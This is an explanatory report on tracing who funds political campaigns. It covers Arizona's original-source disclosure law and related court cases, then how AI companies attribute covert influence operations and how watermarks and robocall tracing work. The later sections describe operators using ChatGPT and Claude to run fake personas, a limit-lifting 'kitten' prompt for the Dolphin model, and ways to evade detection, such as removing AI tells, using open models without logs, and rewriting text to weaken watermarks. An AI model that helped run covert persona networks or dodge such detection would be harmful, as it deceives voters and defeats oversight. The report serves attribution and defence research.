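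The size of the penalty is also a problem because it depends on how much money changed hands, which made sense when a large campaign needed a large budget. If Dunn secretly gave $2,000 through someone else to pay for the software, the penalty would be between $6,000 and about $50,000, before adjustments for inflation. He could run Pete's 400 accounts for a whole election and risk a penalty smaller than the cost of one television campaign.

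## Can the law follow money back to its original source?

Even when fully enforced, federal reporting rules require a group to name only its direct donors. Arizona, Alaska and San Francisco require groups to trace the money further back. Their own regulators enforce these rules, so the FEC's loss of its quorum did not stop enforcement, but the rules cover only state and local elections. For congressional races, supporters of tracing have backed the DISCLOSE Act, a federal bill that has failed in Congress repeatedly since 2010.

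Arizona's law therefore wouldn't show who paid for the campaign against Baker. But suppose Dunn also digs gravel out of riverbeds in Arizona and wants to anonymously defeat an upcoming ballot initiative that would ban the practice.

### What Arizona requires

In November 2022, 72% of Arizona's voters approved Proposition 211, the Voters' Right to Know Act. Campaign Legal Center's *Arizona's Voters' Right to Know Act to End Secret Spending* (2022) says the act aims to give voters full knowledge of the original source of the money behind large campaign expenditures. Campaign Legal Center's lawyers represent the organisation that sponsored the measure.

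Under the Arizona Legislature's *16-971. Definitions*, the Act applies to any "covered person", meaning a person or organisation that spends more than $50,000 on campaign media in statewide campaigns, or more than $25,000 in other campaigns, during a two-year election cycle. Spending by entities that the person controls counts towards the total, so a group can't stay under the limit by dividing its budget among subsidiaries.

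Campaign media includes paid messages in any medium for or against a candidate or ballot measure, along with the research, polling and design behind them. It is unclear whether Pete's unpromoted posts would count as paid.

The Act exempts people who spend only their own money and companies that spend only their own business income. It also exempts candidates' committees, as well as PACs and parties that take no more than $20,000 from any one donor.

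Tracing depends on the definition of "original monies", which covers an individual's personal money, such as wages or an inheritance, and an organisation's income from its regular business. Donations are neither, so a nonprofit funded by donations is not the original source of what it spends. A shell company probably isn't either. If Dunn forms one and puts $2 million into it, the company did not earn that money.

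He might try to disguise the gift as business income, for instance by having his dredging company pay the nonprofit $2 million for a research report. The definition covers only commercial transactions in the ordinary course of the recipient's regular business, so a regulator who found the contract would have grounds to challenge it.

Before a covered person can spend a donor's money on campaign media, it must tell the donor in writing that it may do so and that the donor's name may become public. The donor then has 21 days to opt out, but the covered person can spend the money sooner if the donor agrees in writing. The same section of the Act, reprinted by FindLaw, requires anyone who gives a covered person more than $5,000 to name, within ten days of a written request, each person who directly or indirectly supplied more than $2,500 of the money. The donor must also identify any intermediaries.

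The covered person must file its first report within five days of reaching the spending threshold, and an update within three days of each further $25,000 it spends on a statewide campaign. According to the Arizona Legislature's *16-973. Disclosure reports; exceptions*, the report must identify everyone who supplied more than $5,000 of original money, directly or through others. The covered person must also name the intermediaries that passed on more than $5,000, someone who controls its spending, and anyone it paid $10,000 or more.

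The Citizens Clean Elections Commission, a state agency, enforces the Act through civil penalties. According to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), the commission must also require covered persons to name their three largest original donors on their ads.

### Following $2 million through two nonprofits

Dunn gives $2,000,000 of his own money to Citizens for Open Rivers. A quarry owner adds $12,000 and a retired boatman adds $4,000. Citizens for Open Rivers passes the whole $2,016,000 to a second nonprofit, Salt River Neighbors, to which a cement company also gives $30,000 of its sales revenue. Salt River Neighbors spends all $2,046,000 on ads against the initiative.

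| Where people can look | Ordinary reporting | Arizona's Act, if everyone complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ad | Salt River Neighbors | Salt River Neighbors, plus Dunn, the cement company and the quarry owner |
| Public filings | No donors, or, if Salt River Neighbors counts as a PAC, Citizens for Open Rivers ($2,016,000) and the cement company ($30,000) | Dunn ($2,000,000), the cement company ($30,000) and the quarry owner ($12,000), with Citizens for Open Rivers as an intermediary |
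| Records that the commission can request | Nothing about who gave to Citizens for Open Rivers | The boatman's $4,000 as well |

The boatman's gift is large enough to be recorded but too small to be published. Three dissenting justices in the Arizona case pointed out that the Act does not exempt such records from the state's public records law, so his name might still become public.

The report would also list the consultant if Salt River Neighbors paid him directly, but it would not list a software company he paid.

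Deadlines like these would have made a difference in the Kentucky primary. Arizona requires a PAC that takes large donations and spends heavily in the last 20 days before an election to report within three days. Under Arizona's rules, Kentucky 4th PAC would have had to find out where Tamarack Aspen's money came from.

All of this assumes that the groups in the chain cooperate. The Arizona Supreme Court's majority found it curious that the Act does not expressly require a covered person to ask its donors where their money came from. Salt River Neighbors must still report its original donors, so leaving Dunn out could violate the Act. But it may rely on what its donors tell it unless it has reason to think the information is false, and if it never asks, it will have little information that it could find reason to doubt. A separate provision partly fills this gap by requiring an intermediary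 to hand over the records without being asked, but apparently only if the intermediary is also a covered person.

The notice rule creates a larger gap. The Act's challengers described a donor whose church later gives to a campaign group, so that a public filing lists her as a backer of ads she has never heard of. The majority answered that the Act requires publishing a donor's name only if the donor was notified and could opt out. That protects the churchgoer, but the Act doesn't specify who must notify donors two or three steps back. If nobody notifies Dunn, nobody has to publish his name under the majority's interpretation. The majority left the question to the commission, which could presumably bar groups from spending until every earlier donor above the threshold has been notified.

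The Act also relies on tracing particular dollars. If Citizens for Open Rivers had raised $5 million from several people and passed on $2 million, someone would have to decide whose money made up the $2 million, and the Act's sections on definitions, notices and reports give no method for this. A swap like the one investigators suspected in California in 2012 would be even harder to catch. Dunn could pay for issue ads in another state while a friendly group with other donors paid for the ads in Arizona. The Arizona report would then accurately name the other donors and leave out Dunn.

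### Alaska and San Francisco

Alaska's voters approved a similar rule in 2020. According to Alaska Public Media's *U.S. Supreme Court may consider Alaska's 'dark money' disclosure rules* (2024), it requires people and groups that make large contributions to outside groups in state candidate races to disclose the "true source" of the money. The true source is whoever earned the money, for example through wages, investments or sales. Unlike in Arizona, donors have to report to the state themselves, within 24 hours once their gifts pass $2,000 in a year, so Citizens for Open Rivers would have to report without being asked. Alaska also requires ads to name the campaign's top three contributors.

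Under a rule San Francisco voters passed in 2019, a committee's ads must name its three largest donors of $5,000 or more. If one of these donors is also a committee, the ad must also name that committee's two largest donors, called "secondary donors". The rule might expose Dunn if he gave only through Citizens for Open Rivers and it counted as a committee, but he could avoid being named by sending the money through one more group.

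Viewers can see names on an ad without searching for them, but the names take up space that the sponsor paid for. According to Courthouse News, the committee that challenged San Francisco's rule argued that the notices would distract listeners and drive them away before they heard the message.

### What has happened under these laws

The clearest enforcement case comes from Alaska. Arthur Mathias, an Anchorage businessman, gave $90,000 to the Ranked Choice Education Association, a church in Washington state. The church later gave money to a campaign to repeal Alaska's open primaries and ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. The Alaska Public Offices Commission found that Mathias and his allies had hidden the source of the money and fined them $94,000. IVN's *Alaska Supreme Court Scrutinizes Church-Funded Effort to Undermine Open Primaries and RCV* (2025)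 reported that their appeal was before the state supreme court that November. The fines were far larger relative to the gift than in the 2012 California case.

In October 2024, during the election campaign, the Alaska commission also ordered an investigation into how Families of the Last Frontier reported its major donors, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *US Supreme Court leaves in place Alaska campaign disclosure rules* (2024). The group had raised over $370,000 that year to help conservative candidates for the legislature. By early November, voters can't learn much from an investigation that starts in October.

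There is little evidence on whether the laws changed spending. Arizona's Supreme Court cited the state's public databases to note that donors were still making significant donations. But those databases include gifts to candidates and parties, which other laws already made public. Nobody recorded original donors before the Act, so there is no baseline to show whether a donor like Dunn gave less, gave openly or moved his money to another state.

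The groups that sued over the Act said it could lead them to hold back from campaign media. The Center for Arizona Policy, a Christian conservative group, was "considering" doing so, and the Arizona Free Enterprise Club, which favours limited government, was "likely" to. Both had a reason to emphasise the law's effect on them, though the deterrence studies make some effect plausible.

### How much naming the Constitution allows

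American courts judge disclosure laws by a test called exacting scrutiny, which requires the government to show a "substantial relation" between the disclosure and a "sufficiently important" interest. The test grew out of *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the civil rights group's membership lists at a time when members could be fired or killed if their names were exposed.

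In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court applied the test to campaign finance and upheld a rule that committees must name donors of more than $100. The justices accepted that disclosure would deter some contributions, but thought its benefits to voters and law enforcement justified this effect. They left an exception for groups that could show a "reasonable probability" that naming their donors would lead to threats, harassment or reprisals.

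*Citizens United* (2010) also upheld disclosure rules, by eight votes to one. The group Citizens United wanted to advertise its film criticizing Hillary Clinton without the required notices and reports. It argued that the rules should not apply because its ads did not urge anyone to vote a certain way. The Court held that disclosure rules could cover such ads because voters have an interest in knowing who is speaking about a candidate shortly before an election.

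Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax without her name on them. She had signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers." In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature, but distinguished it from rules that require people to report campaign spending. Dunn's employee who posts under a false name resembles McIntyre. Arizona's Act would not cover her, because it exempts individuals who spend only their own money and requires nothing of people who spend less than the threshold.

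Opponents of original-source laws rely most on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors. The state said it needed the lists to police fraud, but it had rarely used them to start an investigation, and it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential lists on its website. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court struck down the rule for every charity, holding that disclosure laws must be narrowly tailored to the government's interest even if they need not be the least restrictive option. California's rule applied to about 60,000 charities, most of which had nothing to do with elections, and voters were never supposed to see the names. One can therefore accept *Bonta* and still think a state may ask who paid for a particular ad.

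### How courts have applied the test to original sources

| Case | Law | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Gaspee Project v. Mederos* (federal appeals court, 2021) | Rhode Island: groups report large donors to their general funds and name the top five on ads | Upheld |
| *No on E v. Chiu* (federal appeals court, 2023) | San Francisco: secondary donors on ads | Upheld |
| *Wyoming Gun Owners v. Gray* (federal appeals court, 2023) | Wyoming: groups report contributions that "relate to" an ad | Unconstitutional as applied to the group |
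| *Smith v. Helzer* (federal appeals court, 2024) | Alaska: true-source reporting | Court refused to block the law |
| *Rio Grande Foundation v. Oliver* (federal appeals court, 2025) | New Mexico: groups report donors who did not opt out | Upheld |
| *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (state supreme court, June 2026) | Arizona, under the state constitution | Upheld in general, but the challengers' own free-speech claim continues |
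| *Americans for Prosperity v. Meyer* (federal appeals court, September 2026) | Arizona, under the First Amendment | Upheld |

The Wyoming case shows how such a law can fail in court. Wyoming Gun Owners kept all its donations in one account, and the state's rule gave it no way to work out which of them "related to" a radio ad. Wyoming suggested that the group could name every donor, but the court objected that this would expose people who did not support the group's election messages. The court mentioned that one way to narrow the law would have been an earmarking rule, which covers only money given for election ads.

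An original-source law that covered only donations earmarked for campaigning would be almost useless, because groups could leave out nearly all their donors, as Crossroads GPS did in Ohio. Under an opt-out rule, a donor who stays silent after receiving a notice is treated as accepting that the group may use the money for campaigning and publish the donor's name. The appeals court that had ruled against Wyoming accepted an opt-out as one of the safeguards that made New Mexico's law constitutional. Two of its judges wanted the full court to reconsider, according to FindLaw's *Rio Grande Foundation v. Toulouse Oliver*. The foundation asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and New Mexico opposed the request in July 2026.

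The San Francisco case depended on whether voters have any interest in knowing who a donor's own donors are. No on E (2024), the committee that had challenged the rule, called such an interest irrational in its petition to the US Supreme Court. But when a committee's direct donor is a group like Citizens for Open Rivers, voters learn nothing from its name, and one more name might show them who is paying. The committee's argument would make sense if its direct donors were people or familiar organisations. The appeals court upheld the rule, and another panel of the same court upheld Alaska's.

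Critics raise a better objection about the limits of the government's interest in informing voters. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes most campaign finance restrictions, argues that Arizona's law covers more people and more speech, for longer, than earlier laws did. *Brief for Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in the US Supreme Court, argues that lower courts now treat this interest as boundless. If voters benefit from any fact about a speaker, the interest could justify almost any disclosure.

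Arizona's thresholds limit its law's reach, but Alaska's rules can reach much smaller speakers. In February 2026, Alaska's supreme court unanimously upheld minor fines against the Alaska Policy Forum, a think tank, over news releases, opinion pieces and a video on its website that opposed ranked-choice voting. According to Brooks in *Alaska Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of campaign ad disclosure statements*, the group should have reported these publications and said who paid for them. A web page seems closer to McIntyre's leaflets than to Dunn's $2 million.

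The forum asked the US Supreme Court that July to hear the case. One question in the case is whether a state has a good enough reason to make speakers list donors on the message itself, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Alaska Policy Forum v. Alaska Public Offices Commission* (2026). If the forum wins on that question, the ruling could threaten the on-ad donor lists in Arizona and San Francisco while leaving their filings intact.

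The Arizona Supreme Court upheld the Act by four votes to three. It decided the case under the state constitution, because the challengers had brought no federal claim, and relied partly on history. In 1901, before Arizona was a state, the law already required party committees to report their donors, and in 1917 the state required anyone who paid for advertising on a ballot measure to identify themselves. The dissenters answered that none of the early laws required public disclosure of donors to independent nonprofits in the way the Act does. They also argued that the 21-day wait would censor groups that raise money in the last weeks of a campaign. The majority replied that a donor can end the wait at once by consenting when making the gift.

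A federal appeals court rejected a separate First Amendment challenge to the Arizona law on 30 September 2026 (Fischer, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Arizona's anti-dark-money law*). Legislative leaders are pursuing another challenge on separation-of-powers grounds.

### Investigators who ask for donor lists

Reporting rules apply to everyone who spends enough, but investigators sometimes need to demand records from one group, and in 2026 the US Supreme Court made such demands easier to contest. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, for information about its donors. All nine justices agreed that the subpoena injured First Choice by deterring donors, even though no court had yet enforced it (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). Justice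 Neil Gorsuch wrote that donors are deterred even when only officials would see their names (quoted in Mother Jones, *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers*, 2026).

The decision settled only whether First Choice could bring its case in federal court. Arizona's majority distinguished it for that reason and because the Act is a general rule about election spending, while New Jersey was investigating a single nonprofit.

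That distinction protects the Act's reports better than it protects a state's power to investigate. California's regulator got its answer from Americans for Responsible Leadership only a day before the 2012 vote. Today, a nonprofit in that position could also challenge the demand in federal court when it arrived. It might well lose, but it would only have to delay its answer until election day. Arizona's commission probably has a stronger claim to see the records of a group that has already spent $50,000 on ads than those of an intermediary it merely suspects.

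### The argument from harassment

The Arizona challengers' strongest evidence concerned threats. One message to the Center for Arizona Policy said that some people were praying for its staff to die soon, and another promised to "bury every single one of you". The Free Enterprise Club reported threatening phone calls and a vandalised car. An anonymous donor who had supported campaigns on abortion and same-sex marriage pointed to the attempted firebombing of an anti-abortion organisation. The Arizona Capitol Times reported that the groups' lawyers also cited the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

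Courts usually hold that such evidence can justify exempting the group at risk but not striking down the whole law. Many Arizona elections concern bonds, budgets or city councils, and donors to bond campaigns rarely face threats. The majority therefore left the Act in force and let the challengers try to prove that it was unconstitutional as applied to them.

The majority noticed weaknesses in the groups' evidence. The threats had targeted staff, not donors, and PACs affiliated with both groups had published their donors' names without apparent trouble. But the names of donors to the groups' own campaign media had never been public, so the majority thought it unreasonable to demand proof that those donors had been harassed.

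The Act exempts donors who can show the commission a reasonable probability of "a serious risk of physical harm". This is narrower than the constitutional test, which also covers harassment and reprisals, so a donor who expects a boycott of her shop would have to go to court. Few people would pay for a lawsuit to make a $6,000 gift, so in practice the option of going to court helps large organisations and rich donors more than the people with the most to lose.

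The $5,000 threshold does more to protect ordinary donors. California's threshold was $100, so most of the Proposition 8 donors on Eightmaps would not have appeared under Arizona's rule.

The challengers' case now returns to a trial judge, who must weigh the risk to their donors against the value of naming them. If the Center for Arizona Policy wins, its large donors could stay anonymous while the Act applied to almost everyone else. Groups on either side of the abortion debate would then have good reason to bring the same claim, so disclosure could be weakest in some of the most bitterly contested campaigns.

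## How far up the chain can AI companies and researchers see?

Arizona's rules work only if groups like Citizens for Open Rivers tell the truth about where their money came from. An AI company can learn a lot about a campaign without asking anyone, because it can read the messages its customers type. OpenAI and Anthropic have used these messages to identify several firms that run covert campaigns, and Anthropic has traced a few campaigns to governments. But when the customer is a firm working for someone else, the firm may never mention its client.

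### How investigators identify an operator

Suppose OpenAI notices that one account keeps asking ChatGPT for posts in the voice of retired boatmen who are fed up with Congresswoman Baker. It would probably first look for other accounts with the same operator, which might share an internet address, a payment card or a set of instructions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, including one in which a single person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts on Claude, the company's chatbot. A custom program sent the requests, and every batch had the same format: 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 descriptions of images. A format like that is easy to recognise in a new account.

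Linked accounts show that a campaign has one operator, but not who or where the operator is. Internet addresses can suggest a country, but OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, so operators there connect through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make them appear to be somewhere else. The language of the prompts is often a better clue, because people disguise their posts more carefully than their instructions. The operators in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) asked in Russian for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that the writer was Russian.

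The language of a user's prompts shows only what language they speak. In a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), Russian speakers ran a campaign about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The posts defended him and attacked the Argentine courts, so the campaign looks more like the work of his supporters than of the Russian government, although OpenAI did not say who paid for it. A for-hire operator in Pakistan did part of the work and showed ChatGPT instructions from someone else. The instructions required every fake account to post 20 times a day and the operator to send daily updates.

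Investigators search for the text online to find out where it went. One Russian-speaking user in the Rudnev campaign edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October, and it appeared on news sites the next day. The order matters because someone who pastes in an article after publication may only want a translation. Another published article matched ChatGPT's version almost exactly, except that the long dashes were gone, presumably to make it look less like AI writing. A match links a ChatGPT user to a post, but investigators would find the same match whether that user controlled the campaign's fake accounts or was a freelancer who sold it text.

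Public records can add a location or a company name. Facebook shows which countries some pages' managers are in, and several pages posing as Argentine news outlets had managers in Uruguay, Armenia or Pakistan. Anthropic linked about 70 fake news websites to one operator through their shared hosting and traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency.

Contradictory arguments can suggest that an operator works for money. LKM rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, which a believer in either side would have little reason to do. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) drew a similar conclusion about X accounts that posted both for and against China. But the more clients an operator has, the less its output reveals about any one of them.

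Many requests look harmless on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

An AI company's billing records can identify the vendor but not the vendor's client. A financial investigator might find the client's payment to the vendor in bank records, which an AI company can't see. In its sixth annual study of companies that sell fake social media engagement, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, included the Latvian financial intelligence unit's assessment of how traceable the payments are.

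### How sure the investigators are

AI companies express uncertainty in similar terms to intelligence agencies. American intelligence analysts use a scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. They use "confidence" separately, to rate the quality of their evidence. OpenAI wrote that the accounts in its August 2026 case "very likely" originated in Russia and that those in a June 2026 case "likely" originated in China, but it gave no percentages.

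Certainty can vary from link to link within a single case. Anthropic described an attempt to recruit Uyghurs in Syria as aligned with the Chinese government, but had only low confidence that the person running it was a contractor rather than part of the state security service. The weakest common phrase is "consistent with", which means the evidence fits an explanation without ruling out others. OpenAI used it in *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) for a Russian campaign that resembled the work of a marketing company.

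### Where the trails ended

In May 2024 OpenAI and Meta both traced a network of fake accounts to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The accounts posed as Jewish students, Black Americans and "concerned citizens" in North America, and took Israel's side in arguments over the war in Gaza. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), people at the firm used its models to write articles and comments. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts. It told CyberScoop that it relied on "technical and behavioral indicators", but declined to explain further in case the details helped others avoid detection (*Israeli influence operation highlights global disinformation industry*).

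About a week later, the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had ordered the campaign and set aside at least $2 million for it. The ministry did not answer CyberScoop's questions. Applying FARA to the case would require knowing about the link to the ministry, which closing hundreds of accounts had not revealed.

No one has publicly identified the clients in a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). An operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Besides writing comments, Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, reply to or ignore real people's posts. The clients were all outside the United States and had different political aims. Anthropic thought the content looked like that of state campaigns, but had not confirmed that any client was a government. It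 did not name the clients or the operator, and *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (The Hacker News, 2025) describes the operator as unknown.

Researchers outside the companies usually have only the posts to work from. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), a Clemson University study, found at least 686 accounts on X that had posted over 130,000 replies to real users, many of them supporting Donald Trump or attacking Democratic senators. The researchers identified the AI from its mistakes. One account told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. From June 2024, the replies contained remarks about saving kittens, which came from a prompt for Dolphin, a model with few restrictions on what it will write. The prompt tells the model that a kitten will die each time it refuses a request. Dolphin's creator had published the prompt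 on his blog, so anyone could have copied it.

The accounts also took sides in two Republican primaries and supported a voter identification law in North Carolina. Linvill and Warren doubted that a foreign government would care about contests like these, and thought the network too elaborate for a lone enthusiast. They considered a domestic campaign possible, if not likely. A vendor with several American clients would also fit, but Linvill and Warren did not identify an operator or a sponsor.

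The International Burke Institute, the subject of OpenAI's August 2026 report, had a website and a street address in Israel. It published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favorably, and it listed famous scholars as its experts. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 institute articles it checked were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators who promoted the institute with ChatGPT were very likely in Russia, but a few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how those in Israel, the institute and the operators were related. The people in Israel might have either helped run the campaign or believed that they worked for an ordinary think tank.

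The institute rejected the claim that it was not a real think tank, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, by Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that nobody had signed the institute's statement and that the institute listed no founder or leader. At least three current or former Council experts appeared on the institute's website, and none of them had heard of the institute.

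An October 2026 case makes it more plausible that staff can be unwitting. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes a "Social Research Center" that hired people in Latin America to do research. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the evidence suggested these employees did not know they were working for Russians. Interviewing them would probably have led investigators to a fake manager called Mia Clark. OpenAI found signs of a connection to Politology, a Russian organisation with roots in the Wagner mercenary group, but did not attribute the campaign to it.

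| Case | Tool | Operator | Vendor | Sponsor | What stayed unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STOIC, 2024 | OpenAI's models | STOIC staff | STOIC | Israeli ministry, according to the New York Times | How Meta tied the accounts to the firm |
| X accounts found by Clemson, 2024 | An OpenAI model, then Dolphin | Unidentified | Unidentified | Unidentified, perhaps American | Everyone in the chain |
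| Network of 100 personas, 2025 | Claude | Not named | The operator, as a paid service | Several clients outside the US | Whether any client was a government |
| Burke Institute, 2026 | ChatGPT, for promotion | People very likely in Russia | None identified | Unidentified | How the operators and the institute were related |
| Posts against US data centres, June 2026 | ChatGPT | Staff of a private Chinese company, probably | The same company | Perhaps provincial governments | Whether those governments ordered the American posts |
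| LKM, September 2026 | Claude | LKM | LKM | Perhaps clients with a stake in the Congo–Rwanda conflict | Who paid |
| Malaysian election platform, September 2026 | Claude | User linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Istanbul | The same company | None named | Who, if anyone, had bought the service |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, September 2026 | Claude | One person | None identified | Officials of the United Arab Emirates, with high confidence | Whether the dossiers reached their intended readers |
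| Social Research Center, October 2026 | ChatGPT | People apparently in Russia | A fake research centre with unwitting staff | Perhaps Politology | Who received the operators' reports |

### Paperwork that names the client

Anthropic traced the Emirati operation as far as a sponsor because the operator had written a long file of standing instructions for Claude that named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. The operator reused these instructions across hundreds of sessions. Users in three Iranian operations also revealed whom they worked for, by repeatedly mentioning their state institution and having Claude produce documents with official footers. Public sources then confirmed some of these users' jobs.

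Operators' plans and progress reports are more likely than their propaganda to mention who wants the work done, because they are written for colleagues rather than strangers. The posts described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) complained about data centres raising Americans' electricity bills and contained no hint of China. But the operators also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which described how to build believable accounts and avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients.

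This evidence has its own weaknesses. People exaggerate in reports to their bosses, and Anthropic could not verify the view counts that the Malaysian platform recorded for itself. Naming an official as a recipient also doesn't prove that the official asked for the work.

Guessing the sponsor from who benefits is riskier. A user of the Malaysian platform requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, but that doesn't show that he or his staff wanted them. Anthropic suspected that LKM had customers with a stake in the Congo–Rwanda conflict, partly because 318 of the 8,913 articles it published, under 4%, dealt with Congo. Most of the fake accounts that first followed the network were also tied to Congo, which makes the suspicion more convincing but doesn't confirm it.

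If OpenAI investigated Pete, it might find the software company's standing instructions about Baker and the dredging rule, and perhaps a brief from the consultant. It could then truthfully announce that a commercial firm was running a campaign consistent with the interests of dredging companies. Readers would suspect every dredging company on the river, including Dunn's competitors that had paid nothing.

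### Watermarks and provenance metadata

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI system puts into its output. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of which tool made the file and sometimes how people edited it later. Both can show that a picture came from a particular company's model, although a screenshot of the picture won't include the metadata. Pete's posts are plain text on a social network, with no file to attach a record to, so only a watermark could show which company's model wrote them.

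One published method watermarks text by using a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary in half before the model picks each word. The model then favours one half, which researchers call "green". Ordinary writing uses green words about half the time. The odds of at least 40 words out of 50 being green by chance are about 1 in 84,000, so a long post can be strong evidence of the watermark. The odds are about 1 in 170 for at least 16 words out of 20, although the share is the same. An investigator who used that threshold on 100,000 genuine 20-word posts would wrongly flag almost 600 of them.

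A watermark normally identifies the tool. It could also identify the account if the AI company gave each customer a different key or hid a customer number in the pattern. An AI company that keeps its logs could also find the account by searching them for the text of the post. In Dunn's case, either method would lead to the software company's account, because a watermark records nothing about who paid the software company. Rewriting the text with another model would probably weaken or remove the watermark.

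Accidental traces have been useful too. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe a group of websites that republished articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN without saying so. The web address of one site's logo contained part of a prompt for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and some of the pictures still had CGTN's logo on them. The CGTN logo is more useful for finding a sponsor because it showed whose material the site carried, while the prompt showed how someone had made the site. Neither trace proves that CGTN ran the network, since anyone can copy an article.

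### Models that leave no logs

If the consultant ran an open model on his own machine, his prompts would not reach a provider that could log them, ban him or answer a subpoena. The Clemson network switched to Dolphin in June 2024. OpenAI may have had records from before the switch, but it could have seen later activity only if the operator kept using ChatGPT for something else.

In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The status reports described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the programme's own computers. OpenAI then found online activity that matched some of the tactics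 in them. The editing requests therefore allowed OpenAI to learn about propaganda that its model had not written.

The Russians behind the Social Research Center also used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The campaign was the first that OpenAI had rated level five of six on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. An operator with a capable local model could use it for the reports too, in which case OpenAI might have missed one of the most successful campaigns it has found.

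Even operators who use hosted models may spread the work across several companies. The group behind "Stop News" made videos with other firms' tools, and a user who wrote pro-Russian articles for African news sites asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing leads. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan operator, Meta gave OpenAI the lead on the African articles, and OpenAI's information on the Burke Institute helped Meta remove related accounts.

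### What the companies choose to publish

The companies that publish these reports decide which cases to describe and how much evidence to show. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Counting the reported cases therefore would not show that most AI propaganda comes from Russia, Iran or commercial vendors. Brandt argues that AI companies should report on a regular schedule, as social media companies have learned to do.

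The companies also have interests in some of the debates they investigate. OpenAI's June 2026 report exposed Chinese posts against American data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business. OpenAI's president is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, whose network supports candidates who favour data centres. These interests don't make the finding wrong, and OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns many people already had. But outsiders cannot read the prompts behind the conclusion, so they have to trust OpenAI's account.

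In the cases described here, no company named an American operator or client. Two university researchers found the network most likely to be American by reading public posts. American campaigns may use open models more often, or the companies may be more reluctant to accuse people who can sue them at home.

They may also be harder to notice. Many of the clues that gave the foreign operators away were signs that they were abroad, such as Russian prompts or a VPN used to hide a banned country. Dunn's consultant would write in English from an American address and ask for political posts, as many legitimate campaign staff do. If OpenAI caught him, it could close the software company's account without publishing anything, and Joan would never find out that Pete had been part of an investigation.

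## What do AI robocalls and mass-produced public comments show about tracing sponsors?

An AI company that catches Dunn's consultant can close his account without telling anyone, but U.S. federal rules require every telephone carrier to help trace an illegal call when investigators ask. Largely because of this rule, officials could name the consultant behind a robocall impersonating President Biden within 17 days. Nobody has a similar duty to help trace comments sent to regulators under invented identities, and investigators have traced those campaigns much less consistently.

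### A cloned president

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's Democrats got a call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It urged them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in the general election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and paid a New Orleans magician $150 to produce the recording with ElevenLabs' AI voice software.

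The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the rest from emails, texts and interviews. (The Federal Communications Commission regulates telephone and broadcasting companies and is separate from the FEC.) Kramer sent the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and a start time to Voice Broadcasting, a firm that plays messages to lists of phone numbers. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life passed many of the calls to the carrier Lingo Telecom, which put them on the public telephone network.

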